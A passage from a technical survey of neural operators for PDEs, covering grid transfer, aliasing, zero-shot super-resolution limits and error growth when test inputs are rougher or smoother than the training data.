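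The term in h corresponds to classical truncation error and disappears under refinement, but the term in γ remains. If all the constants are 1 and γ = 0.01, halving h repeatedly from 0.1 reduces the bound from 0.110 to 0.060, 0.035, 0.0225 and 0.0163. The order implied by each halving falls from 0.87 to 0.47 and would continue towards zero. An observed order that declines steadily on fine grids can therefore indicate that a learned term has begun to dominate.

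Shaffer and colleagues tested the separation using a known law. They trained the network to reproduce the law to a chosen accuracy, without solving any PDE, then ran it on increasingly fine point clouds in two shapes not used in training. The error fell as h², faster than the bound guarantees. They attribute the extra order to a known cancellation in steady problems of this type.

For advection with diffusion, the method was trained on 100 solutions in a square with one hole and tested on shapes with several holes and a wider range of flow directions. Its error was 1.8%, compared with 40% or more for seven networks that predict the solution directly. The method takes about as much computation as a conventional solver, so its value is in recovering an unknown law from few examples.

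A constraint layer avoids the γ term when the equation is known, because the network can then change only terms multiplied by a power of the grid spacing h. The error in a learned law has no such factor, so reducing γ requires fitting the law more accurately over every combination of values and gradients that will occur in use. A finer grid can extend that range because it resolves steeper gradients.

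## Can a neural operator be used on a grid it was not trained on?

Most of the fitted schemes described so far must be refitted for each grid spacing. Researchers designed neural operators to avoid this. A neural operator is a network meant to map one function to another, such as the permeability of a rock to the pressure of the water in it, and to accept those functions on any grid. It usually replaces the whole solver. If it works as intended, a user can train it on coarse simulations, which take little computation, and then use it to compute solutions on a fine grid. Zero-shot super-resolution means producing accurate solutions on a finer grid than any used for the training outputs.

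### Three designs

The Fourier neural operator (FNO), which Li and colleagues published in 2020, first applies a small network at every grid point to turn the input there into a few dozen numbers, v₀(x). Several Fourier layers follow, each of the form

vₜ₊₁(x) = σ( W vₜ(x) + Σ Pₖ v̂ₜ(k) exp(2πikx) + b ).

Here v̂ₜ(k) is a Fourier coefficient of vₜ, which gives the size and phase of the wave in vₜ with k periods across the domain, and the sum runs from k = −K to k = K. The matrices W and Pₖ and the vector b are learned, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A small network then turns the final numbers into the output.

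The sum multiplies each wave of at most K periods by its own learned matrix and discards the rest. The waves it keeps extend across the whole domain, so a single layer can carry information from one end to the other. The term with W acts at each point separately and lets waves of every length through. No weight is tied to a particular grid point, so in one dimension with K = 12, a layer has 25 matrices Pₖ whether the grid has 64 points or 2,048. Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2022) report in *Neural Operator* that an FNO took 0.005 seconds for a two-dimensional flow on a 256 × 256 grid, compared with 2.2 seconds for the solver that generated its training data.

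DeepONet combines two networks. The branch network takes the values of the input function at a fixed set of points and computes coefficients b₁, …, bₚ. The trunk network takes an output position y and computes the values of p functions there. The prediction is

u(y) ≈ b₁ t₁(y) + … + bₚ tₚ(y),

which a user can evaluate at any y.

The convolutional neural operator (CNO) uses short local filters on several grids of different fineness, much as image-processing networks do. Its input and output are on one fixed grid, so to use it with data on another grid, the user interpolates the input to the fixed grid and the output back.

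### The input grid and the output grid

Kovachki and colleagues call a network discretisation-invariant if, with a fixed number of weights, it accepts the input function on any set of points, gives the output at any point, and converges to a single operator on continuous functions as the input grid gets finer. The FNO meets these conditions. DeepONet doesn't, because its branch network needs the same input points every time. An ordinary convolutional network fails the convergence condition because its filters span a fixed number of grid points, so they cover a smaller part of the domain on a finer grid. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Discretization-Invariance?* that in the limit the filters act on each point alone.

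Under the convergence condition, the network approaches its own continuum version as the grid is refined. Unlike the limit of a convergent classical scheme, this continuum version need not solve any PDE. For example, an FNO with random weights is discretisation-invariant. In the same sense, so is the three-point stencil that we fitted to a single wave, which converges under refinement to 1.188 times the derivative.

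Discretisation invariance also concerns only the input grid, whereas zero-shot super-resolution concerns the output grid. *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* (Subedi and Tewari, 2026) bases its analysis on this distinction. Training data may give the input function at every point of the domain but the output at only 64 points. This happens in practice because users often specify the input themselves and can sample it as finely as they like, but a fine output requires a solver run that takes a lot of computation.

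### How the grid gets into a Fourier layer

The definition of the FNO contains no grid, but a program has to compute the Fourier coefficients v̂(k) from the values of v at N grid points. Because of aliasing, the computed v̂(k) is the true coefficient plus the coefficients of the waves with k ± N, k ± 2N, … periods, which have the same values at the grid points as the wave with k periods.

Aliasing can occur even when the grid resolves the input perfectly, because the nonlinear function σ creates shorter waves. Suppose a layer receives cos(2π·3x) and its σ is squaring, a simple stand-in for the functions used in practice. Squaring gives ½ + ½ cos(2π·6x). On 16 grid points, the next layer computes the correct coefficient for the wave with 6 periods, and if K = 3 its Fourier sum discards that wave. On 8 points, a wave with 6 periods has the same values as one with 2, so the next layer computes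 a coefficient for a spurious wave with 2 periods and height ½ and multiplies it by the learned weight P₂. The same weights therefore produce different outputs from the same input on the two grids. If the model was trained on the 8-point grid, P₂ was fitted with the spurious wave present.

How fast this error shrinks depends on how much of the function lies in short waves. Trautner, Lanthaler and Stuart (2024), in *Discretization Error of Fourier Neural Operators*, measure that by a number s, the Sobolev smoothness, which says how quickly the Fourier coefficients decay. A function with a jump has s just below 0.5, one with a kink has s just below 1.5, and each further continuous derivative adds 1. They prove that the root-mean-square difference between a layer's values on a grid with N points per direction and its continuum values is at most

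C N⁻ˢ.

With s = 2, doubling N cuts the error by a factor of four. The theorem requires a smooth σ, bounded weights, more than 2K points per direction, and s greater than half the number of dimensions. Most of the proof shows that each layer preserves the smoothness of its input, since otherwise the aliasing in later layers would shrink more slowly. *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026) traces the grid error of another architecture to the same aliases, which are the coefficients of the hidden function at frequencies shifted by multiples of N.

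Trautner and colleagues tested two-dimensional FNOs with random weights on grids of 32 to 1,024 points per direction, with a reference grid of 2,048 and inputs of smoothness s from 0.5 to 2. The errors shrank about as predicted, except with two common design choices. The first is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero and so puts a kink into every function that changes sign. With ReLU, making the input smoother than s = 1.5 did not make the error shrink any faster. The second is adding the coordinates x₁ and x₂ to the input. A coordinate jumps from 1 back to 0 at the edge of a periodic domain, and with this jump the error never shrank as fast as 1/N, however smooth the rest of the input was. Using sines and cosines of the coordinates instead avoids the problem.

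A trained network has two kinds of error. If G is the true operator, F the network's continuum version and F_N the same network on N points per direction, then

G − F_N = (G − F) + (F − F_N).

Trautner and colleagues call the first part model discrepancy and the second discretisation error, and their theorem bounds only the second. *On Universal Approximation and Error Bounds for Fourier Neural Operators* (Kovachki, Lanthaler and Mishra, 2021) addresses model discrepancy. It proves that, for Darcy flow (seepage through a porous material) and the Navier–Stokes equations, the FNO size needed to reach a given error grows at most roughly in proportion to the reciprocal of that error. An accurate network of moderate size therefore exists, but the proof does not guarantee that training will find it.

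One experiment by Trautner and colleagues shows that the two parts are largely unrelated. They trained an FNO to compute the gradient of a function, which is less smooth than the function itself. The network's grid error still fell at the rate set by the smoothness of the input, but its continuum limit was visibly smoother than the true gradient. A user who refined the grid would see the output converge cleanly to the wrong function.

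Training minimises the sum of the two parts of the error on the training grid, so one part can offset the other there but not on other grids. Similarly, the learned rates of Krishnapriyan and colleagues offset the Euler method's error at only one time step. Gao and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they trained an FNO on a viscous two-dimensional flow at 64 × 64 points. After one time step, its relative error was 0.22% on that grid, 0.66% at 128 × 128, and larger still on the other grids they tried. As N grows, the error should level off at the model discrepancy, which training on a grid never measures directly.

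Theory does not yet predict how much the error should increase between two particular grids. *Controlling Statistical, Discretization, and Truncation Errors in Learning Fourier Linear Operators* (2024) bounds the error of a single linear Fourier layer trained on one grid and evaluated at full resolution, and leaves the case of two finite grids for future work.

### Points between the training points

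Aliasing is a defect of particular networks, and a better design might remove it. But Subedi and Tewari construct a family of problems for which no method can predict outputs between the training points.

Take input functions v on the interval from 0 to 1, with values between some positive number a and 1. The operator is

G(v)(y) = f(y) ∫ x v(x) dx,

where f(y) is +1 or −1, set by an independent coin toss at every possible grid point y. Every output is a multiple of the same function f, so the operator has rank one, about the simplest kind there is. The training program receives each input in full but each output only at N equally spaced points. The test uses a grid m times finer.

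After one sample, the program can predict every later output exactly at the N points of the training grid. It calculates the integral from the input, then divides the output at each point by the integral to obtain the sign f(y).

A fraction 1 − 1/m of the test points are new. At each of them the output is +c or −c, where c is the integral and is at least a/2. If the method predicts the value F there, its squared error, averaged over the two outcomes of the coin, is F² + c². This is at least a²/4, whatever F is. The mean squared error over the test grid is therefore at least

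(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

on average over all patterns of signs, so for any given method at least one pattern must be this bad. With a = 1, the bound is 0.125 for a grid twice as fine and 0.1875 for one four times as fine.

More samples don't help, because each new sample gives the signs at the same N points. A larger or more flexible network doesn't help either, because the argument applies however the method works.

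Subedi and Tewari trained an FNO on such an operator at N = 128. Its relative error was 0.7% on that grid, 96% on 256 points and 123% on 512. A method that was exact at the training points and guessed by an independent coin toss at each new point would have similar errors, 100% on 256 points and 122% on 512. Predicting zero at the new points instead would give 71% and 87%.

No physical solution jumps at random from point to point, so the construction shows only that a guarantee needs some assumption about the outputs. Subedi and Tewari assume Hölder continuity, which means that

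|w(y₁) − w(y₂)| ≤ c |y₁ − y₂|ᵅ

for every output function w, with fixed constants c and α, where α is at most 1. For α = 1 this simply limits the slope to c. If the true outputs and the network's outputs both satisfy it, then for uniform grids in d dimensions

test error ≤ 2 × (error on the training grid) + 8c² dᵅ N^(−2α),

where the errors are mean squares and N is the number of training points per direction. The reason is that the error at a new point can differ from the error at the nearest training point only by as much as the two functions can change over that distance. The test grid doesn't appear in the bound, so once the training grid is fine enough, the user can refine the output as far as they like.

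In practice the bound can be very weak. A sine wave of height 1 with 8 periods has a steepest slope of about 50. On a training grid of 64 points, the last term is then 8 × 50² / 64², or about 4.9, while the mean square of the wave is 0.5. Guaranteeing a relative error of 1% with this bound would take about 20,000 training points, although 64 points represent the wave exactly. The Burgers shock from the first section, with ν = 0.01 and a drop of 2, has the same steepest slope.

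The condition on the network is also harder to check than the condition on the PDE. Solutions of many diffusion-like equations are Hölder continuous, and solutions for Darcy flow are Hölder continuous inside the domain even when the permeability jumps. An FNO's outputs are also Hölder continuous under mild conditions, but the Hölder constant depends on the learned weights. Training on a coarse grid does not directly limit how much the network's output varies between the grid points.

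If the network also receives its inputs only on a grid, the bound gains a term for each of the two input grids. Each term measures how far the network's output from inputs on that grid is from its continuum value. Transfer to a finer grid then requires discretisation invariance for the inputs and smoothness for the outputs.

Solutions of the inviscid Burgers equation violate the smoothness condition because their shocks are discontinuities. Subedi and Tewari trained an FNO on 640 solutions, each sampled on a 128-point grid. The relative error was 5.8% on that grid, 16.1% at 256 points and 20.5% at 512. The largest errors were oscillations near the shocks.

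### Sampling rate and frequency content

A finer grid usually samples the same waves at more points and also adds waves that the coarse grid could not represent. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, tested these two changes separately, using FNOs trained on standard data sets for Darcy flow, Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations.

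One experiment changed only the sampling. It removed every wave above a fixed limit from the training and test data, then varied the number of grid points. For Darcy flow the limit was 8 periods and the grids had 16 to 128 points per side. The networks predicted waves above 8 periods, although the training and test data contained none. A second experiment changed only the content by keeping the grid at 128 points per side and filtering the data at 8, 16, 32 or 64 periods. The errors in short waves grew as the difference between the training and test limits increased. Burgers' equation and the Navier–Stokes equations gave the same pattern in both experiments.

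Errors on waves missing from the training data are easy to explain. On the 128-point grid, the FNO has matrices Pₖ for waves up to 64 periods. If the training data contain nothing beyond 8 periods, the matrices above that act during training on little more than the waves created by the network's nonlinear functions. Queiruga and colleagues proved for a linear model that training leaves the response to missing components at its starting value, and something similar probably happens here. Errors when only the sampling changes are more surprising, since both grids contain all the information. Aliasing accounts for some of them. Some waves created by σ are folded into the long waves on a 16-point grid but appear as short ripples on a 128-point grid, and Sakarvadia and colleagues did find stripes in the Darcy predictions at 128 points.

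They plotted these errors relative to the energy of the unfiltered data at each frequency. Since short waves often have little energy, the plots show where the errors lie better than how much they matter. The total error is the better guide to size. For Darcy flow without filtering, the mean squared errors, multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over three training runs, were:

| Training grid | Tested at 16 | Tested at 32 | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 |
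|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 × 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 × 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 × 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Each network was most accurate on the grid it was trained on. Moving from 32 to 64 points raised the squared error by about a third, but at 128 points the network trained at 16 points had more than seven times the squared error of the network trained at 128. Moving to a coarser grid also raised the error, by nearly sevenfold when the network trained at 128 points was used at 16.

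Sakarvadia and colleagues report that losses varied across test grids by factors of about 1 for Darcy flow, 2 for Burgers' equation and 10 for the Navier–Stokes equations. The Darcy figure looks too low, since the losses in each row of the table vary by a factor of 3 to 7. In the Navier–Stokes runs, spurious short waves also built up from one time step to the next.

They then looked for other causes by trying activation functions that suppress aliasing, different limits K on the number of waves, and three ways of producing the coarse data from the fine data. The networks still failed on other grids every time. Error levels differed noticeably across six types of processor, but the short-wave errors appeared on all of them.

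One proposed remedy is to add a penalty to the loss that grows as the prediction departs from the PDE. The equation holds on every grid, so the penalty might give the network information about waves that the data lack. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 10%, 25% or 50% of the loss. On all three equations, the networks trained on data alone had the lowest test error, and a heavier penalty raised the error further. Penalties of this kind are known to be hard to optimise, so the result may be due more to the difficulty of training than to a flaw in the idea. According to Gao and colleagues, the original proposal instead used the penalty to fine-tune an operator that was already trained.

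### Keeping the computation on one grid

Another response is to design the network so that the user's grid can't affect the computation. Bartolucci and colleagues (2023) call an operator representation-equivalent if its discrete and continuous versions agree exactly. This is stricter than discretisation invariance, which requires agreement only in the limit as the grid is refined. Exact agreement is possible for band-limited functions, which contain no waves above a fixed frequency, because enough grid values determine such a function completely. However, it is difficult to keep higher frequencies out of each layer's output.

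The CNO does this approximately. It interpolates the function to a finer grid, applies σ there, filters out the short waves, and returns to the original grid. In the squaring example, the program would interpolate cos(2π·3x) from 8 points to 16 and square it there. The finer grid represents the wave with 6 periods correctly, so the filter can remove it and no spurious wave with 2 periods appears.

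Gao and colleagues go further with a cross-resolution pipeline called CROP. Its first layer is a convolution that converts an input on any grid into a band-limited function on one fixed internal grid. Because the internal grid never changes, any network can then process the function, even one that works on only one grid. The last layer converts the result to the user's chosen grid and applies a small network at each point, which can create frequencies above the band limit. The table shows the relative errors of four models they trained on the viscous flow at 64 × 64 points, when predicting from time 10 to time 50 in steps of 1.

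| Model | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 (training) | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNO | 9.45% | 0.58% | 3.35% | 4.65% |
| FNO with interpolation around σ | 39.7% | 0.61% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| CNO with interpolated input and output | 7.7% | 1.98% | 2.95% | 4.2% |
| CROP | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.54% |

Suppressing aliasing in an FNO made transfer worse, plausibly because the maximum number of periods a wave can have still depends on the grid. At 128 × 128 points, the hidden functions can contain waves of up to 64 periods, which the term with W passes on, but no wave in training had more than 32. CROP removes the aliasing and also keeps this maximum the same on every grid.

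The CROP result is impressive but covers a narrow case. If predictions from a 32 × 32 input are as accurate as those from a 256 × 256 input, the coarse input must already contain nearly everything that matters about the flow. The finer grids then sample the same long waves at more points, so the test does not measure accuracy on waves missing from the training data.

Sakarvadia and colleagues trained a CNO and a CROP model on Darcy flow, where waves too short for the training grid matter. The grid had 16 points per side, so it could represent waves of at most 8 periods. Both models reproduced the long waves well, but beyond 8 periods the CNO's output dropped sharply, as its design requires, and the CROP model was inaccurate. Averaged over the test grids, both had a higher error than a plain FNO. On the Navier–Stokes equations, where most of the energy lies in long waves, both models had lower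 average errors than the plain FNO, and even than FNOs trained on several grids, though they still got the short waves wrong.

A band-limited design is therefore a good choice when the training grid resolves everything the user cares about and only the sampling will change. CROP also beat the FNO on high-Reynolds-number flows, which have more fine structure, when Gao and colleagues trained and tested on the same grid. At a Reynolds number of 5,000, CROP's error was 3.8% and the FNO's was 7.3%.

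### A small share of fine data

If some fine-grid solutions are added to the training set, the method can no longer be called zero-shot, as Subedi and Tewari point out, but the added solutions provide information missing from the coarse data. In their coin-toss problem, a single sample on the fine grid would reveal every missing sign.

Sakarvadia and colleagues first mixed two grids. Errors fell on those two but not consistently on the others, so they then mixed all four. In the most efficient mix, most samples came from the coarsest grid. The printed proportions don't add up to one, but the reported data sizes for Darcy flow and the Navier–Stokes equations fit shares of about 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, from coarsest to finest. Errors remained competitive on all test grids. Compared with training on the finest grid alone, the Darcy and Navier–Stokes data took up 96% less memory. Training time fell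 by 86% for Darcy flow and 56% for the Navier–Stokes equations, but by only 3% for Burgers' equation, whose one-dimensional data are already small. DeepONet also improved, but it needed a more even mix. The group attributes this to DeepONet's fixed input points, which mean that it has to predict fine outputs from coarse inputs that contain less information.

Hauck and Zhang give the clearest figures in *Discretization-independent operator learning for partial differential equations* (2025). Their model represents the input by its integrals against a set of learned functions, uses a network to convert these integrals into coefficients, and builds the output from a second set of learned functions. It can use any grid on which integrals can be approximated numerically. They first tested it on a version of the Poisson equation in which distant points influence each other directly. The table shows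 relative errors for models trained on 2,048 samples each.

| Test grid, points per side | Trained at 18 | Trained at 82 | 95% at 18 and 5% at 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 9.4% |
| 18 | 8.5% | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 38 | 21.2% | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| 82 | 20.4% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Average points per sample | 324 | 6,724 | 644 |

Adding about a hundred fine-grid samples to the coarse training data cut the error on the fine grid from 20.4% to 7.9%. The model trained on this mixture was slightly more accurate than one trained only on fine samples, and it needed a tenth of the data. The coarse samples already determine how long waves in the input affect the output, so the fine samples only need to correct the behaviour between the coarse points, which is much the same for every sample.

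Hauck and Zhang also separated the errors caused by coarse training inputs from those caused by coarse training outputs. Coarse outputs led to predictions that were generally right but had local spikes away from the training points, the failure that Subedi and Tewari describe. Coarse inputs caused large errors everywhere. Their model approximates each integral with a sum over grid points, and a learned function can vary wildly between those points without affecting the sum. The sum on another grid is then completely different. A model trained on a grid with 8 points per side had an error of 6.9% on that grid and more than 250,000% on every finer grid they tested.

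Their second example, Darcy flow on a triangle, shows that error can also rise on grids coarser than the training grid. A model trained with 65 points along each edge had an error of 6.0% both on that grid and with 129 points, but 159% with 33 points and over 2,000% with 17. When 95% of the training samples had 17 points per edge and 5% had 65, the errors were between 5.7% and 8.2% on all four grids. The lowest was on the 129-point grid, which was finer than any in training.

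Trautner and colleagues shorten training by starting an FNO on a 32 × 32 grid and doubling the number of points per side, up to 128 × 128, whenever the error on held-out samples has not improved for 40 passes through the data. Early in training, the model discrepancy is so large that the discretisation error from a coarse grid hardly matters. In a test on an elliptic PDE, this substantially reduced the training time. The method still needs a fine solution for every sample, so it reduces the computation for training but not for producing the data.

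Zero-shot transfer does hold in some of these experiments. In the Poisson test, a model trained only at 28 points per side had errors between 8.1% and 8.8% on every grid from 23 to 82 points. The outputs were smooth enough, and the training grid fine enough, for the learned functions to stay accurate between the grid points. But a user could not have predicted this from the error on the training grid. That error was 8.1% for this model and 8.5% for the model trained at 18 points, which failed to transfer. Checking for transfer requires some fine-grid solutions, and a user who has computed them can add some to the training set and test on the rest.

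## What happens when solutions are rougher or smoother than the training data?

The tests in the last section changed the grid. Here the grid stays the same and the functions change. An engineer might train a network on smooth heat sources and then need the temperature for a patchy one, or train on smooth flows and then need to predict one with a shock. The network's accuracy depends on the functions in its training set, which for most neural operators are randomly generated.

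### How the sampler sets the range

Researchers rarely have thousands of measured input functions, so they generate them. The usual generator is a Gaussian random field, a random function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A covariance kernel states how closely the values at two points agree. A common choice is

C(x₁, x₂) = exp(−|x₁ − x₂|²/2l²),

where l is the correlation length. Values much closer together than l are nearly equal, and values several l apart are almost unrelated. The root-mean-square slope is 1/l, so functions with l = 0.2 are two and a half times as steep as functions with l = 0.5.

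The mean squared amplitude at wavenumber k is proportional to l exp(−k²l²/2). For a wave of length 0.5, this is 4% of the value for the longest waves when l = 0.2, and about three billionths of it when l = 0.5. The training data at l = 0.5 therefore contain practically no waves of this length, although their description may mention only the value of l.

In a Whittle–Matérn field, l controls the size of the features, and a second parameter, ν, controls how rough they are up close. The field's squared amplitudes fall like a power of k, and a sample has a Sobolev smoothness (the s of the last section) just below ν.

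### A DeepONet across correlation lengths

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*, trained DeepONets to integrate a function v (u′ = v with u(0) = 0) and to solve a diffusion–reaction equation, uₜ = D uₓₓ + k u² + v(x), with reaction rate k and source v. They drew 1,000 training functions with one correlation length and tested on functions with another, for all pairs of lengths from 0.1 to 1.0.

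The relative error stayed below 1% when the training and test functions had the same length l. It remained small on smoother test functions and rose on rougher ones. For the integration problem, a network trained at l = 0.5 had an error of 0.93% when tested at l = 0.5 and 11.6% when tested at l = 0.2.

The spectra explain this asymmetry. If l is 0.5 in training and 1.0 in testing, no wave has more than twice the mean squared amplitude in the test functions that it had in training. The mean squared error can therefore at most double, as long as the network's error depends linearly on its input. There is no such limit when the test functions are rougher than the training functions. A wave of length 0.5 has about six million times the mean squared amplitude at l = 0.2 that it has at l = 0.5, and the ratio keeps growing for shorter waves.

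Zhu and colleagues measured the size of a shift with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square difference between the functions of two populations when they are paired to make that difference as small as possible. On rougher test functions, the error grew roughly as the distance to the power 1.7 for integration and 2.1 for diffusion–reaction with k = 0.01. With k = 0.5, which makes the equation more nonlinear, the power was 1.9. The distance between l = 0.5 and l = 0.2 is the same in both directions, but only the shift to rougher functions increases the error much. The distance can rank shifts towards rougher functions, but a user also has to know the direction of the shift.

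Tuning a network on held-out data from the training population can increase its error on rougher functions. As Zhu and colleagues widened the network or trained it for longer, the test error first fell and then rose, and the rise began earlier on rougher functions. The network that does best on the held-out data is therefore somewhat too large, or has trained somewhat too long, for rougher functions. Training on more functions of the same kind helped, with diminishing returns.

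On the same integration problem, the trapezium rule, a classical method, can recover its accuracy on rougher functions by using a finer grid. Its error with spacing h is about h²/12 times v′(x) − v′(0). With 100 intervals, we calculate a typical error of 0.004% of the solution for l = 0.5 and 0.014% for l = 0.2, and 200 intervals bring the latter back to 0.004%. The same holds for derivatives. The (p+1)-th derivative of u, which sets the error of a formula of order p, grows like 1/lᵖ⁺¹ for these fields, so the relative error in the slope depends only on (h/l)ᵖ. If l shrinks by a factor of 2.5, a grid 2.5 times finer restores the original accuracy. In three dimensions, with time steps proportional to h, that takes about 39 times as much computation, which the user knows in advance. Evaluating the DeepONet at more output points does not reduce its 11.6% error.

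### Repair with the equation or with measurements

Zhu and colleagues recommend checking each prediction before trusting it. If the PDE is known, the user can compute the prediction's residual, as an iterative solver does. If a few values of the true solution are known, the user can compare the prediction with those. For the diffusion–reaction network trained at l = 0.5, both the residual and the mismatch with known values were close to their usual level on functions with l of 0.5 or more and much larger on rougher ones. A user can therefore set a threshold somewhat above the usual level to flag suspect inputs without a reference solution.

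The flagged cases then need extra information. In the integration example, further training to reduce the residual for the new input cut the error from 11.6% to 1.5%. A network trained from scratch on that single problem reached 1.8%, so the earlier training added little accuracy, though it gives the optimiser a better start. With six or more measured values of the solution, the best methods had errors of about 2%. Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical interpolation method that does not use the DeepONet, had an error of 5.0% with six values and 3.2% with seven.

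These repairs require a new optimisation for every rough input, which gives up much of the speed that makes neural operators attractive. *Extending Neural Operators* (2026) avoids this optimisation by adding a kernel-based correction that controls how a trained operator responds to functions outside its training set. But the correction cannot supply the true response to a wave that neither the data nor the equation has constrained.

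### When smoother inputs are worse

*Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation* (Lara Benitez, Furuya and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite asymmetry. The networks take the speed of sound at each point of a square of rock 1.27 km across and predict the pressure of a 15 Hz wave from a source near the surface. The training set was 25,000 Whittle–Matérn fields with ν = 1. The table gives relative errors for a standard four-layer FNO and for a 22-layer variant trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training. The first row averages six training runs and the other rows average three.

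| Test fields | FNO | 22-layer variant |
|---|---|---|
| As in training, ν = 1 | 16% | 4.4% |
| Rougher, ν = 0.5 | 33% | 18% |
| Smoother, ν = 3.5 | 55% | 23% |
| ν = 1, correlation length doubled | 68% | 24% |

Both networks did worse on smoother fields than on rougher ones. Frequencies missing from the training data cannot be the cause, because by the Matérn formula no wave in the ν = 3.5 fields has more than about 1.3 times the squared amplitude it had in training. The pressure depends nonlinearly on the speed, so the guarantee for linear errors does not apply. A likely reason is that a sound wave accumulates delay along its path, and wide patches of fast or slow rock shift its peaks further than small patches, whose effects partly cancel. The fitted stencil with an 18.8% error on long waves also got worse on smoother data, though for a different reason, so only classical schemes can be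 relied on to do better on smoother data.

The variant was more accurate in every row, but it had five times as many weights, and its error grew by a larger factor than the FNO's. When Lara Benitez and colleagues also widened the range of speeds and made the correlation length depend on direction, the FNO's error at ν = 3.5 reached 114%, compared with 100% for predicting no wave at all.

Rougher data can also cause large errors that do not show up in every metric. *Inverse Born series based neural operators* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs a material's electrical conductivity, trained on fields with ν = 1.5 and tested on rougher fields with ν = 0.5. The relative error on the rougher fields was 54%, but a measure of visual similarity was 0.99 out of 1, and the paper describes the network as robust.

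### Bounds on the error after a shift

Can theory limit the damage in advance? Lara Benitez and colleagues proved a bound of the form

new error ≤ L (training error + W + sampling terms),

where W is a Wasserstein distance between the two populations and L is the product of limits on how fast the loss, the true operator and the network can change. The limit for a standard neural operator multiplies up layer by layer. If each layer can double a difference between two inputs, four layers and a final factor give 2⁵ = 32. A training error of 16% then already permits an error above 500% before we add any shift. Lara Benitez and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are not tight. Stochastic depth keeps the bound from growing with the number of layers, but a finite bound this large cannot explain the measured differences.

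Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, object to the form of such bounds. The distance W does not shrink as training improves, so the bound never goes to zero, whereas the error of real networks sometimes keeps falling. In their experiment with an FNO on the Navier–Stokes equations, the error on rougher inputs kept falling as a power of the number of training samples, but more slowly than the error on the training population.

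Their explanation applies to holomorphic operators, whose output depends on the input's parameters through convergent power series. Many diffusion equations have solutions of this kind. Extrapolating a power series is risky because high powers grow fast outside the training range. For example, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 but reaches 42 at 1.1. This growth does no harm if the coefficients of the high powers shrink fast enough. Adcock and colleagues show that the error on any test population within a stated wider range then falls in proportion to m^(1−1/p), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of samples and p, between 0 and 1, is smaller when the influence of successive parameters fades faster. At p = 1/2, doubling the number of samples roughly halves the error.

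More training data of the original kind can therefore help with a new kind of input. The training inputs must vary in every relevant direction, even if only over too small a range. Queiruga and colleagues' linear model did not meet this condition, because some components were absent from its training data. The proof also applies to networks designed to imitate polynomials, not to an FNO trained in the usual way, and it excludes moving shocks. If a jump moves a distance d, the root-mean-square change in the solution is proportional to √d. The rate of change is therefore not finite at d = 0, so the solution has no power series there.

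For one simple equation, the effect of a shift can be written down exactly. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, consider the Poisson equation, −uₓₓ = f in one dimension. The exact solver divides each wave in f by λ = k². Their learned solver multiplies it by a fitted number h(λ) instead. The squared error in the slope of u is then

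Σ (1 − λh(λ))² f_λ²/λ,

where f_λ is the amplitude of the wave in f. The first factor is the squared relative error of the solver on that wave, and the second is the wave's share of the solution's energy, the total squared slope. Suppose the solver is 1% off on long waves and 50% off on short ones. If short waves carry 0.01% of the energy, the total error is 1.1%. If they carry 10%, it is 16%, with the same weights.

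In four experiments, Dong and Cheng predicted the error on shifted inputs from the fitted h and the input's spectrum, without reference solutions. The method needs a network that treats each wave separately and an equation whose exact multipliers are known, and such an equation can be solved without the network. The method is still useful because it shows that a shift changes the weights in a sum whose terms training has already fixed.

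### Why short waves come last

Training tends to leave the largest relative errors in the short waves. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), Rahaman and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks fit the slowly varying parts of a function first, a tendency called spectral bias. A network trained on a sum of ten sine waves of equal height learned the long waves much earlier than the short ones. One reason is that only a small fraction of possible weight settings produce functions with strong short waves.

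In operator learning, the training inputs can also slow the learning of short waves. A linear FNO with one weight P for each wave, trained by plain gradient descent to match the true multiplier G, has a loss of S(P − G)² for each wave, where S is the wave's mean squared amplitude in the training inputs. A step of size η multiplies the error P − G by 1 − 2ηS, so a wave with a tenth of the squared amplitude takes ten times as long to learn. If the inputs have a correlation length of 0.2 and the wave of length 1 takes 1,000 steps to reach a given accuracy, the wave of length 1/2 takes about 11,000 steps, that of length 1/3 about 550,000, and that of length 1/4 about 140 million, which is more than anyone runs in practice.

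*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) generalises this calculation. Training reduces the error quickly along some directions and slowly along others. When the training inputs are smooth, short waves are among the slow directions in both linear and nonlinear models. The true solution also has little energy in short waves, so even a small remaining error there is large relative to the solution. Rougher test inputs contain more short waves, so the errors in them count for more.

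The order in which a network learns frequencies also depends on the loss. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that DeepONets underfit the rapidly varying parts of the data on both training and test samples, but eventually learned them if they counted heavily enough in the loss. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (2025), the error at wavenumber 36 fell last when the network was fit to known values but first when it was fit to the PDE residual. This is because each derivative in the residual multiplies an error by its wavenumber, so a second derivative makes a squared error at wavenumber 36 count 1.7 million times as much as one at wavenumber 1. This may partly explain why training on the residual repaired the rough cases of Zhu and colleagues.

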